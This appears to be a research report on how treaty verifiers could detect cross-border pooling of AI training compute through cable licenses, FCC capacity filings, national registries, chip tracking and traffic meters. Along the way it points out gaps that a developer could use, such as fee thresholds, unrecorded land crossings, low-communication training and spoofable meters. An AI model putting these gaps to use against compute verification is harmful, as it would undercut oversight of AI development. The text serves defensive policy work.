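A carrier needs an FCC authorization under section 214 of the Communications Act to sell international service from the United States. The grants listed in *International Authorizations Granted* (2026), a regular FCC notice, normally let a company operate as an international carrier and are not tied to a particular cable. The list of holders is also badly out of date. The FCC (2023) counted about 7,000 holders and estimated that only 1,500 were active.

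Carriers also used to report their land circuits every year, but the FCC ended that requirement in an order adopted in October 2017 because it had used the figures only to set fees. The same order kept the undersea cable reports, which the Department of Homeland Security considered critical to its work. Verifiers lost little, because carriers had reported only their worldwide totals of land and satellite circuits, not where the circuits crossed the border.

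Regulatory fees still give some evidence of these links. According to the FCC's *FY 2026 Regulatory Fees* (2026), operators of land and satellite circuits, including private operators, pay $14 a year for each active gigabit per second. Training a trillion-parameter model across sites that exchange data at every step needs 1.6 terabits per second, which would add $22,400 a year to an operator's bill. But the bill doesn't show where the circuits cross, and companies that owe the FCC $1,000 or less in total pay nothing. A link of up to 71 gigabits per second could escape the fee if its operator owed no others, and the same model needs only 67 if the sites exchange data every 24 steps.

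In 2023 the FCC proposed requiring every holder of a section 214 authorization to report the address and coordinates of each facility it used to serve Canada or Mexico, along with the owner, the equipment and the blocks of IP addresses in use, and to update the report every three years. The FCC pointed out that it already had such details for undersea cables but not for land ones. It also worried that carriers could send domestic American traffic through another country without the customer's knowledge. The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal. Even if it had, a company that built a crossing only for its own data centers might not be a carrier, in which case it would not have had to report.

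### Cables under border waters

The cable landing rules can still apply to a land border crossing where there is a river or lake on the border. Neutral Networks, a Mexican-owned company, notified the State Department of three planned crossings into Mexico. At Laredo, Texas, it found no room in the ducts under the existing bridge, so it decided to drill under the Rio Grande. Its *Request for Special Temporary Authority* (2021) describes a pipe 15 feet below the riverbed that never touches the water. The company did not know whether this needed more than its general authorization until FCC staff indicated they preferred a submarine cable license. The FCC granted one in June 2022.

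The second example is Crosslake Fibre, which runs under Lake Ontario between New York state and Toronto. The FCC's *U.S. International Submarine Cable License Numbers* (2026), which covers cables licensed as of the end of 2025, includes both cables but not the other two crossings that Neutral Networks planned. The details below come from Neutral Networks' *Restated Application for Submarine Cable Landing License* (2021), Crosslake Fiber's *Application for Cable Landing License* (2018) and the FCC capacity tables for the end of 2022.

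| | Neutral Networks Laredo Cable | Crosslake Fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the crossing | 251 feet (77 m) | 58 km |
| Fiber pairs | 144 | 96 |
| Design capacity in the application | 28.8 terabits per second | 2,400 terabits per second |
| Capacity in the FCC's tables | 0.3 terabits per second | Withheld |
| American end | A data center in Laredo | An equipment hut near the lakeshore |
| Foreign end | A data center in Monterrey, about 220 km from the crossing | Two data centers in Toronto |

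The Laredo cable has more fiber pairs than Crosslake but only about a hundredth of the design capacity, because the applicants assumed different equipment. Neutral Networks assumed 200 gigabits per second per pair for Laredo, while Crosslake assumed 25 terabits. At 25 terabits per pair, the Laredo cable could carry 3,600 terabits per second. A verifier looking at a short crossing should therefore count the fiber pairs and ignore the stated capacity.

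The 0.3-terabit figure in the FCC's tables is even less useful, because Neutral Networks apparently reported only the capacity it had lit, although the figure was supposed to include unlit capacity. In its application, the company planned to start with one fiber pair carrying two 100-gigabit-per-second circuits, which would already be enough to train a trillion-parameter model with an exchange every 24 steps.

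Crosslake's design capacity is nearly twice the available capacity of all the Atlantic cables in the FCC's tables. The cable first appears in the figures for 2019, when the total for the Americas rose by about 1,854 terabits per second, so it probably accounts for most of that rise. Crosslake sells mainly unlit fiber, which probably helps explain why companies had activated only 5 percent of the capacity they held in the region. At 25 terabits per second, one leased fiber pair could carry an exchange at every training step for a model of about 15 trillion parameters.

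The license files also name companies that never needed a license for their own crossings. Applicants want to show that they face competition, so Crosslake listed eight carriers with existing facilities between the United States and Canada, including Zayo, Bell Canada and Rogers. Neutral Networks referred to "numerous" land cables between the United States and Mexico without naming them. General authorizations sometimes come with useful detail too. The Justice Department reviewed Neutral Networks' authorization because the company has foreign owners, and the company disclosed its plan for a fiber link between Laredo and Monterrey in a letter to the department.

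Other records can show where a route continues inland. Converge Digest's *Crosslake Fibre activates Toronto* (2019) reports that the commercial service continues to a data center in Secaucus, New Jersey, hundreds of kilometers beyond the hut listed in the license file. For the Rio Grande crossing, Neutral Networks needed approval from the City of Laredo, Mexico's telecoms regulator and the International Boundary and Water Commission, which manages the river for both countries. The commission's approval depended on five state and federal agencies. Each of these offices may hold documents that the FCC does not.

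Operators have a small financial reason to stay off the FCC's list. An operator with 300 gigabits per second lit on a cable under the river would owe $26,745 in fees for 2026 if it were classed as a submarine cable, compared with $4,200 for the same capacity on the bridge.

A verifier using only federal records could establish that fiber links Laredo with Monterrey and New York state with Toronto, and learn who owns those two cables. It could also compile a long list of carriers that might have other crossings. It could not show that two particular sites have no link, because most land crossings have no federal file.

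### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and since 2022 it has allowed only limited growth. In 2024 it had more than 1.4 gigawatts of data centers, and the government announced room for at least 300 megawatts more. Developers had meanwhile turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, where land and power were easier to get. Johor now has several large data center parks, including one at Kulai, about 30 km north of the strait, that belongs to the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. YTL has installed Nvidia chips there.

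If each country had its own cap on chips, a developer that had reached Singapore's could connect its chips there to chips in Johor, which would count toward Malaysia's cap. The fiber between the two sites can be well under 100 km long, similar to the 83 km link between sites that WhiteFiber sells as a single cluster.

Two roads cross the strait between Singapore and Johor, the Causeway at Woodlands and the Second Link at Tuas, and carriers run fiber along both. A new rail link offers a third path. An undersea cable, SEAX-1, joins Singapore with Johor's east coast. Public cable maps show SEAX-1 but not the fiber on the crossings.

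In Singapore, a company that builds a network to serve others needs a facilities-based operator license from the telecoms regulator, IMDA. In Malaysia, the Communications and Multimedia Commission issues one license for owning network facilities such as cables and another for providing network services over them. A builder also needs permission from whoever controls the road or bridge on each side. The telecoms licenses cover a company's whole network, so a carrier that adds a cable to the Causeway does not need another telecoms license for that crossing.

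Both regulators publish the names of license holders. A verifier could compare the two lists and trace the companies' owners to find the groups able to offer an end-to-end link. The lists would not show which road a carrier uses, how many fiber pairs it has there or who leases them. Even a large flow of data between the two sides would be weak evidence of AI training, because companies in Singapore already use Johor for backups and ordinary cloud services.

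The border has so few road and rail crossings that inspecting them would help more than the paperwork does. Inspectors from the two governments could open the ducts, count the cables and ask each cable's owner who its customers are. Both governments would have to cooperate, and the inspections would miss a short cable laid under the strait, which would fall under the seabed rules.

### A border inside the European Union

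A carrier that wants to join data centers in the Netherlands and Germany can lay cable along any of the many roads, railways and pipelines that cross the open border. Under the European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 EU directive, neither country can require an individual license for this. A general authorization lets companies operate without waiting for a decision, though a country may ask them to notify the regulator first.

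The directive fixes the contents of the notification:

- the company's name, legal form, registration number and address
- its website and a contact person
- a short description of the network or service
- the member states concerned
- the expected starting date

Countries may not add to the information required in the notification, so a regulator cannot use it to ask for the route, the number of fiber pairs or the customers. BEREC, the body of EU telecoms regulators, keeps a database of the notifications, and Germany's regulator publishes a list of companies that have notified it. In Germany the duty to notify applies to public networks and services, so a company that leases unlit fiber between two of its own data centers would normally not appear on the list.

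Records made for construction work are more precise. In the Netherlands, anyone who plans to dig with a machine must first ask the Kadaster, the national land registry, what lies underground, and the owners of cables and pipes must supply their positions. Someone who asked about a stretch of border road would learn whose cables run there. EU countries must also run information points where network builders can look up existing ducts and poles, but the EU's definition of this infrastructure excludes cables, including unlit fiber.

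A verifier using only the official notifications could learn that a company operates in both countries and roughly what it sells. It might also find the crossing in the digging records, but it would not know the capacity or where the traffic ends. These gaps would matter less if an agreement treated the EU as one party with one cap, since member states would then gain no extra allowance by pooling.

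### China's international gateways

The Chinese government keeps a complete record of authorized crossings but publishes little of it. The Telecommunications Regulations of 2000 require international traffic to pass through gateways that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has approved. Rules from 2002 reserve those gateways for state-controlled carriers and include a separate category for gateways in border areas. In practice, the three companies that run them are China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile.

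A Chinese AI company that wanted a lawful link to a site in Kazakhstan would have to lease it from one of the three carriers. In a 2017 notice, the ministry also limited leased international lines to the customer's own internal use and prohibited using them to connect domestic and foreign data centers for telecoms business. The carrier would therefore know the customer, and the ministry could demand the contract. If China cooperated with a verifier, China could answer a question about land links in days, while the United States would have to ask hundreds of carriers.

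That advantage disappears if the Chinese government supports the project, because the party the verifier suspects would then control the evidence. Military networks may also cross the border outside the civilian system.

Outsiders learn about China's land crossings mostly from the neighboring country. In 2018, Pakistan opened a fiber route of about 820 km from Rawalpindi to the Chinese border at the Khunjerab Pass, and Nepal Telecom announced a link with China Telecom through Rasuwagadhi. Such announcements give the place, the date and sometimes the initial capacity, but carriers have no reason to announce later upgrades. Neighbors such as Russia and Laos also publish less than most of the countries that China reaches by sea.

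Delay measurements, which revealed the land cable across Russia, would not detect a private line between two AI sites. A verifier could instead ask China for its list of approved border gateways and compare it with the crossings that its neighbors have announced. A crossing missing from the Chinese list would justify a question to both governments.

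## What a verifier can conclude from the records

A verifier who suspects two sites of pooling compute has to establish a chain of facts, whether the link between them crosses the border by land or by sea. A registry may cover only some of those facts.

| What the verifier must establish | Records that bear on it | How far they go |
|---|---|---|
| A cable exists | Maps, license files, charts | Settle it for nearly all long cables, but not for short ones or land crossings |
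| It joins the right countries | License files, maps | Settle it for a direct cable, and only suggest it for a route through a third country |
| It has capacity to spare | License files, commercial lists | Suggest it, since design capacity includes what the owners have already sold |
| The suspected company controls some of that capacity | License files, FCC capacity reports | Settle it for owners; the public files are silent on most lessees |
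| The capacity is lit | FCC capacity reports | Silent for most single cables, because companies keep the figures confidential |
| The link runs to the two computing sites | Addresses of submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE), land-fiber contracts | Silent in public, except where a company announces a cable between its own data centers |
| The traffic comes from training | None | Silent |

The last row is empty because no official who grants a license looks at what the cable carries.

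A record is evidence of pooling only if it is more likely to exist when the sites are pooling compute than when they are not. The odds of pooling after seeing the record are the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of those two likelihoods. Companies build cables between rich countries for many reasons, so the ratio for a cable alone is about one, and finding it barely changes the odds. The purchase of a fiber pair linking a company at its compute cap to its foreign partner might be ten times as likely if the two were pooling. That would raise a verifier's estimate from 1 percent to about 9 percent, enough to justify asking questions but not making an accusation. These numbers are illustrative.

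The same chain of facts could clear a company, because it can't pool compute over a cable if any one of them is false. But the verifier would need nearly complete records. Even if a company owned nothing on any cable between two countries, the verifier would still have to rule out a lease from a reseller, a route through a third country and a land crossing.

### A site in Virginia and a site near Dublin

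Suppose an American AI company has reached its cap at a site in Northern Virginia and has a partner near Dublin. An analyst could use FCC records to find cables between the two countries in a few minutes. The capacity tables for the end of 2022 list three that land in both the United States and Ireland: AEConnect-1, GTT Atlantic and Havfrue. All three are still on the list of licensed cables for the end of 2025, where GTT Atlantic has the new name EXA North and South.

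The lists differ on two cables. The capacity tables give Iceland as a landing point of AEConnect-1, although public maps show the cable landing only in New York state and western Ireland. The cable was formerly called Emerald Express, a project that planned a branch to Iceland, so the entry probably describes a branch that was never built. TeleGeography (2024) lists an Atlantic cable, EXA Express, that is missing from the FCC's list. It runs from Halifax in Canada to Ireland and Britain, so it needs no American license, but a carrier could reach it from Virginia over land.

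A future cable can appear in planning records before it appears on the license list. Amazon's Fastnet was not on the list at the end of 2025. Since then, Amazon has received permission for a landing station near Lisavaird in County Cork, according to The Southern Star's *Amazon gets approval for West Cork cable landing station*. It has also begun a public consultation on bringing the cable ashore at Owenahincha (Healy, 2026, *Amazon begins consultation on transatlantic data cable*). Telecompaper's *Amazon progresses Maryland PFE hub for Fastnet US-Ireland link* reports that Worcester County, Maryland, must change its planning code before Amazon can put up a building for the cable's power equipment at the American end.

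It is harder to establish whether the three existing cables have spare capacity, because their operators keep the current figures confidential. The FCC's tables have never included a public figure for AEConnect-1 or Havfrue, and the latest one for GTT Atlantic is 13.8 terabits per second at the end of 2018. That is more than eight times what the trillion-parameter example needs with an exchange at every step. Spare capacity also seems likely because companies had activated only a third of the Atlantic capacity they held in 2022, but that is an average for the whole ocean.

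The verifier next needs to know who controls the capacity. Meta and Google are among Havfrue's owners, so the license file would answer this for either of them. If a company leases a wavelength from a carrier, its name appears in no public file, so the verifier cannot use these records to connect it to the cable.

The license files are also old. According to their file numbers, the applications date from 1999 for EXA North and South, 2014 for AEConnect-1 and 2018 for Havfrue. All three therefore followed the shorter list of requirements that applied before July 2026. Licenses last 25 years from the start of service, so the oldest should need renewal soon, and that would probably produce a fuller file.

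American officials could learn more from the confidential capacity reports due in March 2027, which should cover any fiber pair or spectrum leased to Ireland. However, the FCC has a different purpose for this information. It told the budget office in April 2026 that data on who controls SLTE would help it find licensees with more exposure to foreign adversaries. An American company and an Irish partner would not stand out in that search, so officials would have to look for them specifically. The reports also end at the landing point. To follow the link to a particular data center, officials would have to ask the carrier that runs the land fiber.

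### A site in Johor and a site on Batam

One site could be at Kulai, in Johor, and the other less than 100 km away on Batam, an Indonesian island just south of Singapore that has several data centers.

Public maps show that cables join the two countries. SEAX-1 lands at Mersing in Johor, at Changi in Singapore and on Batam, and other cables cross the Strait of Malacca farther north. SEAX-1's owner advertises 24 fiber pairs, which suggests spare capacity. The maps do not show how many of those pairs are lit or who uses them.

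The FCC's tables for 2022 show another possible route between Malaysia and Indonesia, through Singapore. None of the listed cables lands in both Malaysia and Indonesia, but Asia America Gateway lands in Malaysia and Singapore, and Echo lands in Singapore and Indonesia. A carrier could join the two cables in Singapore. Each cable has a public license file, but a customer who used both would not be named in either file.

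National permits add little beyond the names of licensed carriers. Indonesia also published a decree in 2021 that fixes the corridors and landing points for undersea cables. A cable ship working outside those corridors would attract attention, but adding a wavelength to an existing cable inside them requires no ship and probably no new permit.

The public evidence therefore shows at most how much data the cables could carry. In the Irish example, the verifier could at least use American filings to learn whether the company owned part of a cable, and American officials could consult a confidential file. Neither Malaysia nor Indonesia is known to collect yearly reports on who holds capacity, so even a cooperative official might have to start by writing to the carriers. That would not take long, because each country has few licensed landing partners.

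The verifier could also conclude little from failing to find a suitable cable. The crossing is short enough to need no repeaters, so a new cable could be hard to notice. A link could also cross the land border between Malaysia and Indonesia on Borneo, which is about 2,000 km long, although that would be a long detour for these two sites.

### How the amount of traffic changes the answer

Both examples leave open how much data the sites need to exchange, and the usefulness of the records depends heavily on that.

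| Kind of pooling | Link it needs | Public records | Confidential filings in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training of the largest models | Whole fiber pairs, perhaps a dozen or more | New cables, and the few owners with enough pairs | Fiber-pair deals and large rises in activated capacity |
| Less frequent exchange | One wavelength or part of one | The cables and carriers that could supply it | Little, because a wavelength disappears in the carrier's total |
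| Very low-communication training | An ordinary internet connection | Nothing | Nothing |

Cable records are most useful for detecting synchronous training of the largest models. A pool on the scale of Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design would fill half of a 24-pair Atlantic cable even if the sites spread each exchange over a whole training step. To get that much capacity, a company would have to build a cable, buy several fiber pairs or already own them. Only a few companies own that many pairs on one route. This is also the only case where finding nothing is informative. If a company has no large holdings on any route between two countries, and nobody has built a new cable, it is probably not training a model of that size across the sea. It might still do so over land, where one cable can hold hundreds of pairs.

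Whether a verifier can detect a smaller synchronous run depends partly on the cable. The trillion-parameter example needs four wavelengths for an exchange at every step, which a carrier could supply without selling a whole fiber pair. A verifier might notice those wavelengths in a confidential report on a small, old cable but would almost certainly miss them on a new one.

When the sites exchange data about every 24 steps, the traffic fits in a single wavelength, and the records can only help a verifier decide whom to ask. For Virginia and Dublin, that would mean the operators of the three cables, the owner of EXA Express and the companies that resell their capacity. The verifier would then need the contracts, some of which would describe ordinary private lines between data centers. A contract for a wavelength doesn't show whether the line carries training traffic or backups.

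Training that communicates very little looks like ordinary traffic on any cable. Exchanging the trillion-parameter model's updates every 500 steps, at 4 bits per number, takes less than one gigabit per second on average. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concluded that slow links may be enough for some large training runs, based on a simulation that extrapolates well beyond published experiments. Licenses, maps and capacity reports would not help a verifier find such a run, and searching traffic records for it would produce a great many false alarms.

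### Data carried on disks

Some data transfers need no network link. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding data for training an AI model. Their employer, a Chinese company, had rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center and planned to train the model there and bring it back to China.

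Neither cable records nor a meter on every cable into Malaysia could have shown this transfer. The arrangement was not pooling as defined here, because all the training chips were in one place. But it gave the company much of the benefit of pooling by letting it use computing power in a country where the chips were available. Under a national compute cap, the obvious protection would be to count the rented chips toward both the customer's total and the host country's.

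Disks are less suitable for the repeated exchanges that pooled training requires. A trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per number takes up two terabytes, which a courier could carry in a pocket. But if each training step takes ten seconds, a daily flight would allow only one exchange every 8,640 steps. The small model trained across three supercomputers exchanged every 1,000 steps and was already clearly worse than the version trained at a single site. Couriers make more sense for moving training data out and a finished model back. Whistleblowers and the data center's customer records are more likely to reveal such shipments than airport searches.

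### Counting chips or checking cables

Low-communication methods and disks both support the objection that a verifier should study chips instead of cables. A chip can do only so much computing in a year, so a count of chips gives an upper limit on how much training anyone can do, which a count of cables does not. Cables also carry everyone's traffic, whereas advanced AI chips have few uses outside AI and come from a handful of factories.

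Scher and Thiergart recommended tracking chips for similar reasons. They argued that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor and that chips are closer than buildings to the activity an agreement would restrict.

Rahman's remedies for distributed training also concentrate on chips, people and money:

- **Chip tracking.** Owners would report when they acquire, transfer or scrap AI chips. New chips could also prove roughly where they are by answering signals from known servers, since the reply cannot travel faster than light.
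- **Cluster registration.** Governments would decide which clusters to register by their memory as well as their computing power.
- **Financial records.** Investigators would look for large hardware purchases that companies had split up to avoid attention, as they already do with bank payments in money-laundering cases.
- **Whistleblowers.** An operation spread over many sites needs more people to install and maintain it, and any of them could report it. Rahman's model is an American securities program that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty.

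Rahman also proposes short-notice inspections, which have a precedent in the visits the United States and Russia made to each other's nuclear sites. Inspectors would do best to visit several suspected sites at once, because training that uses the newest methods can continue after losing one. Rahman does not recommend capping internet bandwidth or monitoring internet traffic, because a determined developer would be expected to get around both. The countermeasures the paper rates do not include cable licenses or capacity filings.

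This is a strong case for putting chips first, particularly against secret sites, but a chip count can miss joint training across borders, which matters under a per-country cap. Suppose the sites in Virginia and Dublin are both registered, inspectors have counted every chip, and each site is within its limit. The two companies may still be training one model together. To find out, the verifier has to ask about the connection between the sites.

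For that narrower job, cable records have the advantage that they already exist and are cheap. The FCC estimates that its revised capacity reports cost about $101,000 a year for all filers combined, plus about $37,000 in agency staff time. The total is about the price of four or five H100 chips. The true cost is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that paralegals do most of the work, but it would still be far less than the cost of tracking millions of chips.

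These records are most useful for testing what a company has declared. A spectrum lease between Virginia and Ireland is normal business for a cloud company, so on its own it is weak evidence. If the company had formally told the verifier that it had no private link to Ireland, the same lease would contradict that statement. It would then be much stronger evidence, because an honest company would be unlikely to hold the lease and deny having the link.

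Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives a reason to add cheap checks even when each is weak. Drawing on earlier work in cryptography, it argues that a party who wants to cheat secretly will hold back if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If chip tracking and inspections would catch a cheater half the time, and an independent check of cable records would do so one time in ten, together they would catch a cheater 55 percent of the time. A cheater also has to keep the false declaration consistent with what carriers, cable owners and equipment suppliers have filed.

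Weak checks also produce false alarms. Cankaya warns that a technical mismatch does not show whether someone cheated or something malfunctioned, and that treating every error as a violation would soon destroy an agreement. Cable records contain many innocent mismatches, such as AEConnect-1's landing in Iceland. The parties would therefore need to agree in advance on how to respond to a mismatch, starting with a written question to the owner and moving to an inspection only if the answer fails to explain it.

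### What an agreement could add

Each party could declare every private link between one of its registered AI sites and a computing site abroad. The declaration would name the cable or land crossing, the carrier, the capacity and the building at each end, facts that no public registry brings together. A verifier could compare it with license files and capacity reports. For American cables, officials could also trace a declared link to a contract, because the FCC already requires companies to keep the documents behind their capacity reports for three years and its staff may audit them.

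Data center owners would probably resist a declaration requirement. In the 2025 debate over American cable rules, INCOMPAS argued that the FCC would exceed its legal authority if it required landing licenses from all capacity holders, including data center owners. A declaration is much less burdensome than a license, but a government might still need a new law to require one from a company that only rents a wavelength.

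Inspectors with access to the submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) could confirm that a declared wavelength is lit, that no undeclared wavelength runs to the same partner, and that the fiber continues to the declared building.

Inspectors would have to measure a link to learn whether it carries training traffic. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested interconnect limits, which cap the data moving between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart favor these limits, and Scher supervised the project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team. Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each, joined them with a 100-gigabit link, and installed software that counted the data passing between the machines.

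| Work the machines did | Traffic between them |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of language models with 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Training with DiLoCo, exchanging every 500 steps | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes per second, with almost nothing in between |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Answering in text | About 10 kilobytes per second |

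DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it still triggered an alarm set at one megabyte per second. Text, image and video generation stayed below that limit except at the start of each job, when loading the model onto the chips exceeded it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts or having a server that the verifier trusts check the model first.

They also propose using one megabyte per second as a hard limit, so that the network blocks anything faster. Even at 4 bits per number, a single exchange for the trillion-parameter model would then take almost six days.

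The test used only four chips and small models, so it is weak evidence of how a busy commercial data center would behave. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their software "trivially spoofable" because it runs on machines that the suspected party controls. They also did not test reinforcement learning, which needs much less communication than pre-training, or methods that train only a small part of a model.

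The result is hard to apply to pooling for a more basic reason. Limits on the connections between small groups of chips would suit a site that is only allowed to serve users. But a compute cap lets each site train models up to a certain size, and that training needs the fast connections these limits would remove. For sites allowed to train, the meter has to go on the links that leave the site.

Those links carry more varied traffic than the two test machines did. With an exchange every 24 steps, the trillion-parameter example would send about 720 terabytes a day in each direction, which should stand out on most private links. With an exchange every 500 steps at 4 bits, it would send about 9 terabytes a day, less than many routine data set copies. A verifier who measured only volume could easily miss the smaller exchange, unless the owner had to explain every large transfer.

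Cankaya proposes a way to check such explanations without the operator handing over confidential data. Inspectors would attach network taps, simple devices that copy the traffic passing through a link. The taps would give the verifier only signed hashes, short codes calculated from the data that change if anyone alters it. The operator would keep the data on site. The verifier would later pick some of the records at random, and the operator would have to enter them into an isolated on-site system that checked whether they matched the declared work.

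Cankaya designed the system for chips inside data centers, and presents it as a working draft that invites corrections. On a link between two declared sites, the tap would have to sit inside the data center, before the operator encrypts the traffic for the cable. The system also depends on inspectors controlling the wiring. They would have to check every cable that enters the building, because a tap records nothing from a fiber that bypasses it.
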